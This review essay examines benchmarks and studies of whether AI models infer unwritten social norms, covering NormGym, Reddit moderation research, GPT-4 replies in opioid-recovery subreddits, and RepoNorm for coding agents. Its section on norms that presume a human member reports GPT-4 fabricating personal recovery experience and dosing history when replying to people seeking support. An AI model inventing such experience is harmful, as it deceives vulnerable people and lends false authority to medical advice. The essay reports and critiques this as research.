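Each norm is a function *w* that equals 1 for a permitted move and 0 for a forbidden one. The sanction is *ω* = 1 − *w*, so a move is sanctioned exactly when it breaches the norm. The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus 20*ω*. It earns 10 points for each goal, so the penalty for a single breach equals the total reward for the task.

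The 50 norms fall into four families.

| Family | Norms | Example | What the newcomer has to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door | Where an agent goes |
| Procedure | 11 | After each move, wait for one turn | How and when an agent moves |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue one step to the right of the counter, then straight back | Where the others stand |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right door | Who gets what |

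The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where all but one of the background agents are programmed to follow the norm. At each step the newcomer sees a picture of the room and a list of positions, then returns its reasoning, an action, its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. Its prompt includes an instruction to infer the group's norm, unlike LoSoNA's plain prompt and the newcomer's instructions in the debate experiment. NormGym therefore measures whether a model can infer a norm when instructed to, but not whether it would try to without that instruction.

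After the 200 steps, the newcomer can no longer revise its last guess, which stays in its prompt. It then plays three test episodes in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. If the norm forbids the bottom door, for instance, the newcomer has to sit close to that door before it leaves.

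The main measure is joint success, which requires the newcomer to complete both goals without a single breach. Counting breaches alone would not be enough, because an agent can avoid them all by standing still. The benchmark's reinforcement-learning baseline, a small neural network trained from scratch for a million steps on each norm, sometimes did this. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, one version completed all its goals in the café. With the penalties, it completed 10.7% of them and did nothing but wait in 19.3% of episodes.

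### How the models scored

| Joint success | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

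The figures for the four families are from the café setting. Four smaller open models were also tested, and none scored above 4% overall in either setting.

Opus 5 and Sol scored only three or four points lower in the new layouts. They had evidently learned something more general than a safe route through the café, which is good evidence that they can apply a norm in a new situation.

The ranking of the top two models is less certain. Each model had one learning phase per norm, and all the tests for that norm depend on its final guess. The 150 café episodes therefore test only 50 attempts to learn a norm. If each guess had either succeeded or failed in all three episodes, the standard error of each model's score would be about 7 points. Opus 5's 11-point lead over Sol could then be luck, though its 31-point lead over Gemini would be much harder to explain that way.

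### Separating inference from compliance

Sol failed 56.0% of its café tests when it had to work out the norm, but only 9.3% when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Telling it the norm removed about five-sixths of the failures (46.7 of 56.0 points). The rest are failures to comply, in which Sol broke a norm it had been told or didn't finish the task.

The same figures give a rough estimate that Sol found the norm in about 49% of cases (44.0/90.7). This assumes that Sol can succeed only after finding the norm, and that it then succeeds 90.7% of the time.

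| Family | Success when told | Success when not told | Implied rate of finding the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 100.0% | 69.4% | 69% |
| Procedure | 84.8% | 45.5% | 54% |
| Coordination | 91.7% | 20.8% | 23% |
| Allocation | 84.8% | 48.5% | 57% |

Sol's difficulty with queues is thus almost entirely in inferring the required shape. This may be because many of the queue shapes look alike at first. The bend, zigzag and staircase all begin with one step to the right and one step away from the counter, and only then differ. A newcomer that sees only short queues can't tell which of these shapes the group requires. But Opus 5 passed 66.7% of the same tests, so the evidence was often sufficient.

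The estimate treats each guess as either right or wrong, but many were partly right or combined a true rule with false ones. Believing false rules can also stop a newcomer from finishing its task. Sol completed 86.3% of its goals when it had to guess the norm and 99.7% when it was told, which suggests that some wrong guesses kept it away from places it needed to reach. The 46.7 points therefore include the effect of believing false rules as well as the effect of missing the true one.

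In SNIC and NormAct, stating the norm may only have reminded the models of something they already knew. Sol could not have known in advance which door a simulated café forbids, so its improvement when told the norm is better evidence that it had failed to infer it. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with Opus 5 or Gemini, so it is unclear whether Gemini scored zero on procedure norms because it failed to infer them or because it failed to follow them.

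### What the human score means

The human joint success rate of 88% is based on only the best attempt at each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 participants, who each attempted two norms from a random selection of 25, for an average of four attempts per norm. The best attempt succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms.

An average participant could have done much worse. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). So the typical participant may have done slightly worse than Sol or far better. Li and colleagues say they ran the human test to check that the tasks are solvable. It shows that for most of the norms, but it can't show that people are better at this than models.

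### Learning mainly from one's own breaches

Li and colleagues also examined how the newcomers' guesses changed, using an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score each guess from 1 (unrelated to the true norm) to 7 (the same rule). The judge scored guesses at all 200 steps for seven models and 50 norms, giving 70,000 scores. Thirty people reviewed a sample of these scores and agreed with about 70% of them. The reviewers saw the judge's score and explanation before answering, which probably made them more likely to agree.

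The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm. The guesses improved most after the newcomer broke the norm itself, less after it saw someone else punished, and barely at all after it saw others comply. Human participants, by contrast, mostly said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

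An ideal learner would also show some of this difference. With the numbers used earlier, a compliant choice multiplied the odds by 1.46 and a punished one by 41, so it takes about ten compliant choices to match one sanction. Compliant moves are also far more common, and each would change even a good learner's mind only slightly. But this can't explain why a newcomer learns more from its own punishment than from somebody else's, since both are equally clear evidence that a move was forbidden.

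In one run, Sol believed at step 40 that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. By step 96, it had seen other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it still held the belief. It revised the belief only after one of its own moves was sanctioned.

In NormGym every breach draws a sanction, so the first of those 173 moves was enough to disprove the belief. Sol may not have known that every breach is sanctioned. Its prompt defines a red cross as the sign of a breach, but doesn't specify that every breach produces one. Even if Sol thought that only 5% of breaches were punished, the chance of seeing no sanction in 173 breaches would be 0.95¹⁷³, or about 0.00014. If Sol had started out 99% sure of its belief, it should have ended up about 1.4% sure.

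The prompt may be part of the problem. The main text mentions a lasting record of observed violations, but the appendix describes a much narrower one. The newcomer's prompt includes its last ten steps, with everyone's positions, and up to five earlier steps at which the newcomer was punished. The record doesn't show when other agents were punished. The red crosses marking their punishments appear only in the current picture and disappear one step later, unless the newcomer has mentioned them in its reasoning or its guess. Human participants used the same interface but could remember the crosses they had seen.

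This could explain much of the difference between learning from one's own breaches and learning from other people's. It is a weaker explanation for Sol's resistance to revising its guess. In any ten steps Sol saw about 31 of the 173 moves, and if it assumed that only 5% of breaches were punished, it would be unremarkable for 31 breaches to go unpunished (0.95³¹ is about 0.2). But the prompt also includes Sol's latest guess and its confidence in that guess. A Bayesian learner needs no other record of past moves, because its current probability already reflects them. Sol could therefore have lowered its confidence a little at each step.

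Sol may also have failed to detect that the moves contradicted its belief. Checking the moves requires calculating the distances between agents and matching each agent to its shirt colour, several times per step. Adding other agents' sanctions to the written record would show how much the prompt matters, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Extra rules and an irrelevant habit

The newcomers' final guesses often included rules that did not exist. Opus 5 frequently listed four or more rules for a community that had one. Of all the rules it listed, 43% were invented and 29% repeated the instructions, such as avoiding collisions. In a community whose queue had to bend to the left, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several off-limits areas. Sol listed fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct.

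Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, which makes sense because following an unnecessary rule often doesn't interfere with the task. A newcomer that avoids a harmless corner of the café can still order and leave. Joint success can therefore be high even when a model hasn't separated the norm from everything else it has observed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also accepted about two false norms for each true one, so inventing rules isn't unique to language models.

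Li and colleagues tested this separation more directly with Sol. They took eight norms on which it had scored 100% and gave all the background agents an additional habit that nobody enforced. The agents all left by the same door if the norm concerned movement or timing, and waited for a turn after each move if it concerned places or resources.

Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the two norms that forbid a door. In one of these cases, it took the other agents' pauses as signs of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. So the habit misled Sol, although less directly than if Sol had copied it.

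This looks like the opposite of the indiscriminate copying that Wynn and colleagues found. However, they measured copying directly, and joint success doesn't measure it. A newcomer that paused after each move would take longer but could still reach its goals without a breach. Sol may have copied some of the pauses and still scored 100%. Li and colleagues checked which rules Sol stated, but don't report how often it behaved like the others.

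When the habit was to use the same exit, the task discouraged copying because it specified which door the newcomer should use. A newcomer that followed the others to a different door would fail its second goal.

NormGym also makes it easier to discover that a habit doesn't matter. A newcomer that takes two steps in a row and sees no red cross has learned, just by walking normally, that pausing isn't required. The newcomer in the debate experiment had fewer such chances. Silence there also applied to a whole message, which could differ from the others in dozens of ways, while a red cross follows a single move.

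The models and norms differed too. Sol is much stronger than the models in the debate modules, and it was tested only on norms it had already learned perfectly. Because of that selection, its 100% scores are weaker evidence about harder norms, and the two declines are less alarming. A model that gets a perfect score partly by luck will tend to do worse the second time, with or without a new habit. Repeating the eight norms without the habit would have shown how much of the decline was due to chance.

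Together, the experiments suggest that a strong model can often avoid mistaking a habit for a norm when sanctions are clear and it can test its guesses. They don't show that Sol would resist copying in the debate, or that the debate's models would do better in the café.

### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues then tried to teach this ability to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, with a separate version for each family. The held-out norms resemble the training ones. For example, one version was trained on norms that forbid the left or the bottom door and tested on one that forbids the right door.

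Training took four forms. In the first, the model read a history of events and picked the norm from a list. In the second, it chose the next move and earned a reward if the move was permitted and as fast as any other. In the third, it judged whether another agent's move would break the norm, and the fourth combined the second and third. The model gave four answers to each question, and training made an answer more likely if its reward exceeded the average of the other three.

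| Training | Accuracy on the training task, before and after | Joint success with held-out norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| Picking the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Moves and judgements together | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned each training task, and the accuracy figures include held-out norms. But little of this improvement carried over to the café. With 51 test episodes, 13.7% is seven successes and 3.9% is two. The combined training probably helped, but there were too few successes to rank the other three reliably.

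Some of the gain from 0% to 13.7% may also come from imitation. Before the training described above, every version except the one that only judged others' moves was trained to imitate successful runs by other language models on the training norms. The version without this step scored the same as the untrained model. Li and colleagues don't report how well the model did after imitation alone.

After training, the model's guesses still barely changed when it saw others comply or get punished. This is less surprising given that most of the training didn't reward accurate guesses. When choosing a move, the model earned a small bonus for stating any guess, right or wrong. Training did reward the right answer when the model picked the norm from a list, but a newcomer in the café would have no such list. These methods did not teach a small model to learn from others, but the results are weak evidence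 about larger models or training that rewards accurate guesses throughout an episode.

### A simpler world than a real group

Li and colleagues acknowledge that NormGym simplifies social life. The norm never changes, sanctions are public and immediate, and the other agents follow scripts. Real groups may have several norms at once, members who behave differently, and feedback that is sometimes wrong. The newcomer can only move or wait, not sanction others, so the benchmark doesn't test enforcement.

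Most of these simplifications should make the norm easier to learn, so the models' failures are stronger evidence about their ability and their successes are weaker evidence. Reliable sanctions help the most, because one unpunished breach in NormGym is enough to rule out a candidate norm. With the less reliable sanctions in the earlier example, each unpunished breach multiplied the candidate norm's odds by only 0.6, so a learner starting at even odds would need to see nine to bring the probability below 1%.

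## Reddit communities and the norms their written rules leave out

Real groups punish breaches less reliably than the agents in NormGym's café, but some keep a record of the punishments. On Reddit, moderators remove comments from their own forum, called a subreddit, and ordinary members vote comments up or down. Researchers have used both the removals and the votes to identify norms that the written rules leave out.

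Subreddits' written rules leave out a lot because they are general and similar across communities. A newcomer who reads "Be civil" still doesn't know what that subreddit counts as uncivil. For *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits. At a typical moment, about 72% of these subreddits had a rule about respecting others, and 75% had one about spam or low-quality content.

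### Norms from removed comments

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) ran the first large study of this kind, *The Internet's Hidden Rules*. They saved comments as people posted them, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. They left out replies to removed comments because moderators often delete these along with the comment above them.

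Researchers trained a classifier for each of 100 subreddits to tell removed comments from kept ones. They then ran all 2.8 million removed comments through every classifier to predict whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed them. Some comments would have been unwelcome nearly everywhere (at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal), others only in a group of similar subreddits or in a single one. Three annotators read typical examples and named the norm that each set of comments broke.

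"The Internet's Hidden Rules" identifies 8 norms that hold across most of Reddit, 21 that groups of subreddits share and 15 that belong to single subreddits. The most widespread include norms against slurs, personal attacks and criticism of moderators. Some of the narrower ones are harder to guess. Several subreddits remove comments that only say thanks, perhaps because they add nothing for other readers. Moderators of r/AskReddit remove comments that cite Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule forbids it.

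Norms specific to a single subreddit have the weakest support. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score of 71% (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 100% is perfect). A comment counted towards a single subreddit's norms if that subreddit's classifier predicted removal and the others mostly didn't, which also happens when that one classifier wrongly predicts removal. One norm listed for r/askscience is against "offering commerce tips", and the example is "i could offer 25k so i think around somewhere there". That comment probably comes from a forum where people trade game items, and perhaps nobody has ever posted anything like it in r/askscience. The annotators were also outsiders who couldn't see the surrounding conversation, and they failed to identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined.

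### Reading the criteria out of a classifier

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) studied the same removals in *Decoding the Rule Book*, but used classifiers that can score a single phrase. They trained one classifier for each of 97 subreddits, on equal numbers of removed and kept comments.

During training, the program cuts a random stretch of words out of a comment. From "You asked a stupid question" it might take "a stupid", which leaves "You asked … question". A language model gives each piece one score for removal and one for keeping. The program adds up the two pieces' scores and converts the totals into a probability:

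P(removed) = softmax(*s*(piece 1) + *s*(piece 2))

Training then adjusts the model so that this probability matches what the moderators did. Since the cut can fall anywhere, the model learns to score fragments of any length, which let the researchers later score phrases of one to nine words on their own. They put the results in a table with a column for each subreddit.

| Phrase | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
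|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Tesla" | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

A word can score high without itself being forbidden. "Russian" scores high in r/politics because users there accused one another of being Russian spies.

In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" and "thinking about starting" predicted removal. The subreddit has a written rule against separate threads about one's own team, so the classifier probably learned to recognise breaches of that rule. The r/Games results show more of what written rules leave out. Place names such as "Utah" scored unusually high, which suggests that its moderators enforce the common rule against off-topic comments very strictly. The names of games and companies also scored unusually high, and when Kim and colleagues read the comments, they found that many criticised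 a company. A rule about civility or quality would not lead a newcomer to expect such criticism to predict removal.

The dates of the comments may explain some of the game titles. The removed comments span ten months, but the kept ones come only from October and November 2016. A game that people discussed mainly in February 2017 would appear mostly in removed comments, and a classifier could learn to treat its title as a sign of removal.

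Kim and colleagues also had language models write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod" (moderator), and 16 of 60 classifiers predicted that all 50 would be removed. In the real data, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing "mod" in 16% of subreddits. The 90% figure appears to come from the balanced data, where half of all comments were removed, whereas moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit. A 90% removal rate in balanced data means that the word is nine times as common in removed comments as in kept ones. At Reddit's 5% removal rate, the odds of removal would be 9 × 5/95, or 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. Mentioning moderators is still risky in these subreddits, but most comments that do so would stay up.

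### Similar rules, different tolerance

Kim and colleagues grouped phrases whose scores rise and fall together across subreddits to see how communities differ on personal attacks. Direct insults such as "you are an idiot" averaged 0.84. A milder group, which they call "boundary-crossing advice", averaged 0.57 and scored much lower in one of the six subreddits they plotted. They suggest that unrequested guidance is acceptable where people come for advice.

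This is plausible, but the groups are only loosely separated, and the one for advice includes harmless phrases such as "please do not". The scores can show which phrases each subreddit's moderators single out, but not which subreddit is stricter overall, because the researchers balanced the training data. A subreddit that removes one comment in a hundred therefore looks the same in training as one that removes one in five.

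The classifiers' performance is better evidence that removals depend on the community. Kim and colleagues measured it by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random removed comment above a random kept one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A standard classifier trained on each subreddit's own removals reached 0.90, while one trained on pooled removals from 60 subreddits reached 0.80.

ChatGPT, without any such training, reached 0.59 when asked whether moderators would delete a comment from Reddit, and 0.72 when told which subreddit it was in. Adding the subreddit's written rules lowered this to 0.63. The researchers conclude that the real criteria often can't be inferred from the rules, but the drop may have other causes. The prompt with the rules asked whether the text was prohibited, not whether moderators would delete it. The rules may also have been years newer than the comments,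 and Leibmann and colleagues found that subreddits keep a set of rules for only 378 days on average. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules did help, raising ChatGPT's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained classifier scored 0.82.

### What removals and votes can't show

A removal shows that one moderator, or a bot that a moderator set up, objected to a comment. Members and other moderators may disagree, and the record often doesn't show what the objection was. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, only about 16% of comments (594,000 of 3.7 million) came with a usable reason. A comment that stays up is even weaker evidence of a community's norms, because moderators may not have seen it. Moderators also benefit from some of the norms they enforce, most obviously the one against criticising moderators.

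Votes come from many more people, but a comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) depends heavily on how many of them saw it. Suppose 5% of readers upvote a comment and nobody downvotes it. If it appears early and 1,000 people read it, it scores 50. If the same comment is posted a day later and 40 people read it, it scores 2. People may also upvote what is already popular. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge all of these problems in their own use of scores in *VASTU*.

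Upvotes are also difficult to treat as evidence of norms, because they may express only a preference. Members may upvote a joke because they enjoyed it, without expecting anyone else to be funny. A downvote is closer to a sanction, but the score combines upvotes and downvotes, so a comment at zero may have been ignored or may have received many of both.

The two records could partly correct each other. A popular comment that a moderator removed would show where moderators and members disagree. Goyal and colleagues excluded removed comments from their data, so their test can't detect such cases.

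### GPT-4 in five opioid-recovery communities

In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) used votes to help compile a list of norms, then checked a model's replies against it. They studied five subreddits about recovery from opioid use, including r/OpiatesRecovery and r/Suboxone (named after a medication for opioid addiction). Such forums are a main source of support for many people with this addiction.

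The list has three sources. The first is the subreddits' 42 written rules, which yielded six norms about replies, including one against prescriptive guidance such as unsolicited advice on doses. The second is a set of 50 posts whose comments had very different scores. For each post, two graduate students compared the highest-rated comment with the lowest-rated one and wrote down why members might have preferred the higher-rated one. The two comments had to be of similar age, which reduces the timing problem. The third source is 61 papers on online health communities. The combined list has 25 norms, of which 21 can be checked in a single reply.

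The comparisons leave much to the students' interpretation. One post asked whether anyone regretted going on methadone, another medication for opioid addiction. In the highest-rated comment, a formerly homeless member described a new life with a flat, four cats and a dog. The lowest-rated comment was "Yes, biggest mistake of my life". The students concluded that members value lived experience and hope, and dislike stigma and very short replies. The two comments differ in all of these ways, so any of them could explain the votes. Many of the papers concern other conditions, such as cancer or dementia, so a norm that comes only from them, such as reflecting a person's feelings back to them, may not be a norm of these five subreddits.

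GPT-4 then wrote replies to 17,341 posts from 2018 to 2021 that asked for support. Llama-3 70B judged whether each reply followed each norm.

| Norm | Source | Replies that followed it | Judge's F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect anonymity | Rules, papers | 94.37% | 0.94 |
| Avoid information overload | Votes, papers | 85.24% | 0.76 |
| Use the community's own terms | Votes, papers | 80.42% | 0.81 |
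| Combat stigma | Rules, votes, papers | 71.16% | 0.75 |
| Avoid prescriptive guidance | Rules, votes | 65.01% | 0.74 |
| Instil hope | Votes, papers | 60.27% | 0.95 |
| Match the support to the need | Rules, votes, papers | 60.01% | 0.95 |
| Share lived experience | Votes, papers | 30.02% | 0.71 |
| Cite sources | Votes, papers | 5.14% | 0.70 |

Most replies avoided overwhelming the person with information, and 60.27% offered reassurance about recovery. But 34.99% broke the norm against directive guidance, for example by proposing a schedule for reducing a dose. And 39.99% didn't fit what the person needed. For example, GPT-4 suggested methadone to someone who had asked how to recover without medication.

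Some of these figures are less exact than they look. The judge sometimes counted a reply as prescriptive when it only repeated a dose that the person had mentioned, and it sometimes took "I completely understand your frustration" for lived experience. Such errors would make the 34.99% and the 30.02% too high, but it made errors in the other direction too. The published accuracy scores don't allow a correction, because they seem to average over both kinds of label. (For some norms the F1 score is lower than both of the figures it combines, which is impossible for a single label.)

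A bigger gap is that Mittal and colleagues didn't score members' own comments for comparison. Members may also cite sources in only 5% of their comments. Several norms also apply only in some situations. For example, someone who asks how a drug test works may not need hope, so a reply that offers none doesn't breach the norm.

### Default fit and inference

GPT-4's prompt contained the post and the subreddit's name and description, but no votes, rules or other comments. The results therefore show how well the model's default manner fits these communities, but they can't show whether it could infer their norms.

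Mittal and colleagues report that GPT-4 followed the written rules on anonymity, selling and self-promotion most often, and suggest that its training data probably included such rules. A simpler explanation is that little would lead a model to advertise a clinic anyway. GPT-4 broke the rule against prescriptive guidance, which is also written, in about a third of replies, perhaps because assistants usually give specific advice.

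This version of GPT-4 also dates from June 2023, and newer ones may give different advice. Goyal and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, on a related task. They took 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% by score in their subreddit and half from the bottom 70%, and asked the models to tell the two groups apart.

| What the model saw | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
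|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Also the subreddit's name and description | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Also the comment being answered | 0.62 | 0.55 |

GPT-5-mini's AUC was barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With three rated examples from the same subreddit, GPT-4o reached 0.60 and GPT-5-mini remained at 0.53. A much smaller model, trained on each subreddit's comments, reached 0.74.

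The comparison puts the large models at a disadvantage. They could answer only yes or no, while the trained model gave graded probabilities, which usually raises AUC. The basic prompt also asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, and a model that accounted for that base rate would rarely say yes. This helps explain why the models rejected over 80% of the comments that members valued, which Goyal and colleagues criticise. Even if a comment's features were four times as common in the top group as in the rest, its odds of being in the top group would be 4 × 5/95, a probability of 17%. The prompt gave no indication that half of the test comments were in that group.

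Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on a community to recognise what it values. Their results support this only weakly, because a single model trained on all 15 subreddits reached 0.73. Most of what the trained models learned was apparently common to these subreddits. Training on pooled subreddits reduced accuracy much more in Kim and colleagues' study of removals. This suggests that what moderators remove varies more between subreddits than what members value, although the two studies used different subreddits and models.

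Three examples also give a model very little to infer a norm from. A better test would give a model several hundred scored comments from one of the recovery subreddits, have it write replies, and compare them with replies it wrote without seeing those comments.

### When following the norm is the mistake

Three researchers with clinical expertise in substance use read 50 of GPT-4's replies for each norm and looked for possible harm. They found it in replies that followed the norms as well as in replies that broke them.

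The clearest cases involve validation, the norm of acknowledging someone's struggles and treating their feelings as understandable. When one person wanted to stop taking medication for opioid addiction, GPT-4 replied, "Your feelings of wanting to be off are completely valid," without mentioning the risks. The experts would have gently asked why the person wanted to stop, then guided them towards something safer if necessary. The norm against directive guidance also caused problems. Some people seemed to need urgent medical attention, but GPT-4 hedged so much that its advice was unclear.

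These replies may follow only a crude summary of the norm. Members of these subreddits gave low scores to comments that recommended quitting opioids abruptly, so they probably don't expect one another to endorse every decision about treatment. Their norm may be closer to "accept the feeling and question the plan". If so, the judge's one-line definition is partly at fault, and an agent that had inferred the norm properly would have done better.

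Members of these communities use words such as "addicts" and "clean", sometimes jokingly about themselves. The judge counted these words as following the norm of using the community's own terms, but the US National Institute on Drug Abuse lists them as stigmatising. A model can copy the vocabulary accurately and still insult someone, because whether the joke is acceptable depends on who makes it.

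### Norms that presume a human member

Members of these subreddits value replies from people who have been through recovery. GPT-4 sometimes invented such experience. In one reply it wrote, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself and share your frustration." In another it claimed to have started on 2 mg, called that a bit high and recommended a lower dose. The second reply is more dangerous because readers may trust a dose more when it seems to come from experience.

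The judge counted such claims as following the norm. It also credited 35.18% of replies with following the norm of presenting oneself as a trusted expert, including some that invented years of learning. An honest AI would fail both norms, so it could pass at most 19 of the 21. Training a model to score well on the whole list would reward it for lying. Making the model better at inferring norms wouldn't help, because it would only learn more precisely what it has to fake.

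The prompt may have made the inventions more likely. It called for a reply that "could be offered" on the subreddit, without specifying whether GPT-4 should write as itself or draft for a member. A member who has quit Suboxone might reasonably want a first-person draft, but GPT-4 had no information about any such member, so it would still have had to make up the details.

An AI with access to members' comments could honestly meet part of the need by reporting what they have said about reducing their dose and linking to the comments. The formerly homeless member offered evidence that someone in the same position had recovered, which an AI can't do. For posts that need such evidence, Mittal and colleagues suggest a label discouraging AI replies, and they want developers to train models to refer these posters to a human.

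r/Suboxone, one of the five subreddits, has a written rule that encourages people to disclose when they have used AI. Mittal and colleagues left this rule out of their scoring because checking it would have meant studying how people post AI-written replies. A reply that opened with a disclosure that a language model wrote it would have followed the rule but still failed the norm of sharing lived experience.

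## Software repositories and conventions the task does not mention

Software projects, like subreddits, have some norms that their written rules leave out. A contribution to a software project also has to work, and researchers can check that separately by running it, so they can find contributions that complete the requested task but break the project's norms.

### Why working code can break a norm

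A repository is the folder that holds a project's files and a record of past changes to them. Someone who wants to change a public project usually opens a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can discuss, accept ("merge") or close. Most projects also have tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. A test for a sorting function might give it three names and check that they come back in alphabetical order. The changelog lists what is new in each version and is written mainly for users.

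Tests of this kind only check what the code does. Suppose a contributor changes how the sorting function treats capital letters and leaves this out of the changelog. Every test can pass, but users who install the new version won't know why their lists are in a different order. A maintainer then has to write the missing entry or ask for it. Norms about changelogs, documentation and style mostly save other people this sort of work.

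*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNormBench, a set of 121 programming tasks from six projects. The benchmark scores whether an agent's code works and whether the agent followed the project's norms.

One task concerns Jinja, a tool that fills in templates for web pages. Qwen 3.5 Flash had to let a grouping function ignore letter case. It wrote the code, added tests and updated the function's description, and its change passed all 171 functional checks. However, it didn't add a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires but the task description didn't mention.

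Another task concerns Tiktoken, which splits text into the units that language models process. Its encoder cannot accept surrogates, half-codes that some systems combine to represent characters such as emoji. The existing code catches the error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment beside it gives the reason. DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way to encode text in chunks. It kept the safeguard in the existing code, as the task required, but its new code sends text to the encoder without it. The change passed all 18 functional checks.

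The agent only had to find and follow Jinja's norm, which is in the repository. It would have had to infer tiktoken's, because only the existing code and its comment suggest that new code needs the safeguard too. It is also debatable whether tiktoken's is a norm at all, since code that fails on text the rest of the program can handle has a bug, and a nineteenth functional check could have caught it.

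### How RepoNorm infers a convention

He and colleagues also built RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's norms before any task begins and gives them to agents as a set of files. It takes written norms from guides and configuration files. To find unwritten ones, it looks for patterns in the code and then searches for counterexamples. For each norm, it records the required behaviour, the files covered, the conditions under which the norm applies and any exceptions.

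RepoNorm's worked example uses Jinja's filters, which are functions that transform a value inside a template. Its language model detects that `first` and `random`, which each pick one item from a list, both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty, although their code differs. It then generates a candidate rule that any filter turning a list into a single value returns "undefined" for an empty list.

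The system then lists every function in the file and checks whether each one supports the proposal, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. If there are too many functions, it checks a sample.

| Filter | What it returns for an empty list | First proposal | Narrowed proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `first`, `last`, `random` | Undefined | Supports | Supports |
| `min`, `max` | Undefined | Supports | Supports |
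| `sum` | Its starting value, normally zero | Contradicts | Not covered |
| `join` | Empty text | Contradicts | Not covered |

The exceptions make sense, since the sum of no numbers is zero but an empty list has no first item. RepoNorm therefore narrows the convention to filters that select an item from their input. It also doesn't count the agreement between `min` and `max` as two independent pieces of evidence, because they share code. It can then search the project's history, which shows that Jinja's developers kept the undefined value when they reorganised these filters. A final check accepts the norm, rejects it or leaves it for a person to review.

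Narrowing a rule after seeing the exceptions makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is. The new rule fits all five filters partly because RepoNorm chose its scope to fit them. That scope is a natural one here, but a system could save almost any rule by excluding whatever doesn't fit. Filters that Jinja's developers added later would be a better test.

Existing code also shows only what developers have done, not whether maintainers would object to a new filter that returned zero. RepoNorm labels such patterns "observed" to separate them from norms that a project requires or recommends. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, these patterns are evidence of a convention. Evidence of sanctions would come from discussions where maintainers criticise or reject changes, but RepoNorm doesn't use them.

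### What the collected norms changed

Three fairly small models attempted all 121 tasks, first without RepoNorm's files and then with them. The table gives the average share of applicable norms they followed.

| Norms | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Contribution norms, such as tests, changelog and style | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
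| Norms about the code's behaviour | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Norms that the task doesn't state explicitly | 52.1% → 61.3% | 50.1% → 55.8% | 43.4% → 49.7% |

He and colleagues report the improvements as relative gains, of 7.42–10.77% overall and 31.64–45.44% for contribution norms. The largest gain, 45.44%, is a rise of 15.4 percentage points for DeepSeek, which still broke about half of the contribution norms. In a third condition, the models received general documentation about each project instead of the norms. Their overall compliance changed by less than two points in either direction, so the improvement probably came from the norms and not just from the extra text.

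GPT-6 Astra judged 258 of a sample of 300 norms that RepoNorm collected (86%) to be correct in every detail. Two human reviewers checked a smaller sample, and where they agreed with each other, the model agreed with them about 90% of the time. But RepoNorm's files fully covered only 35 of the benchmark's 160 norms (22%) and partly covered another 28, so agents must often have broken norms that the files didn't contain. A less cautious version fully covered 84 norms, at a precision of 75%, but the researchers didn't try it with the coding agents.

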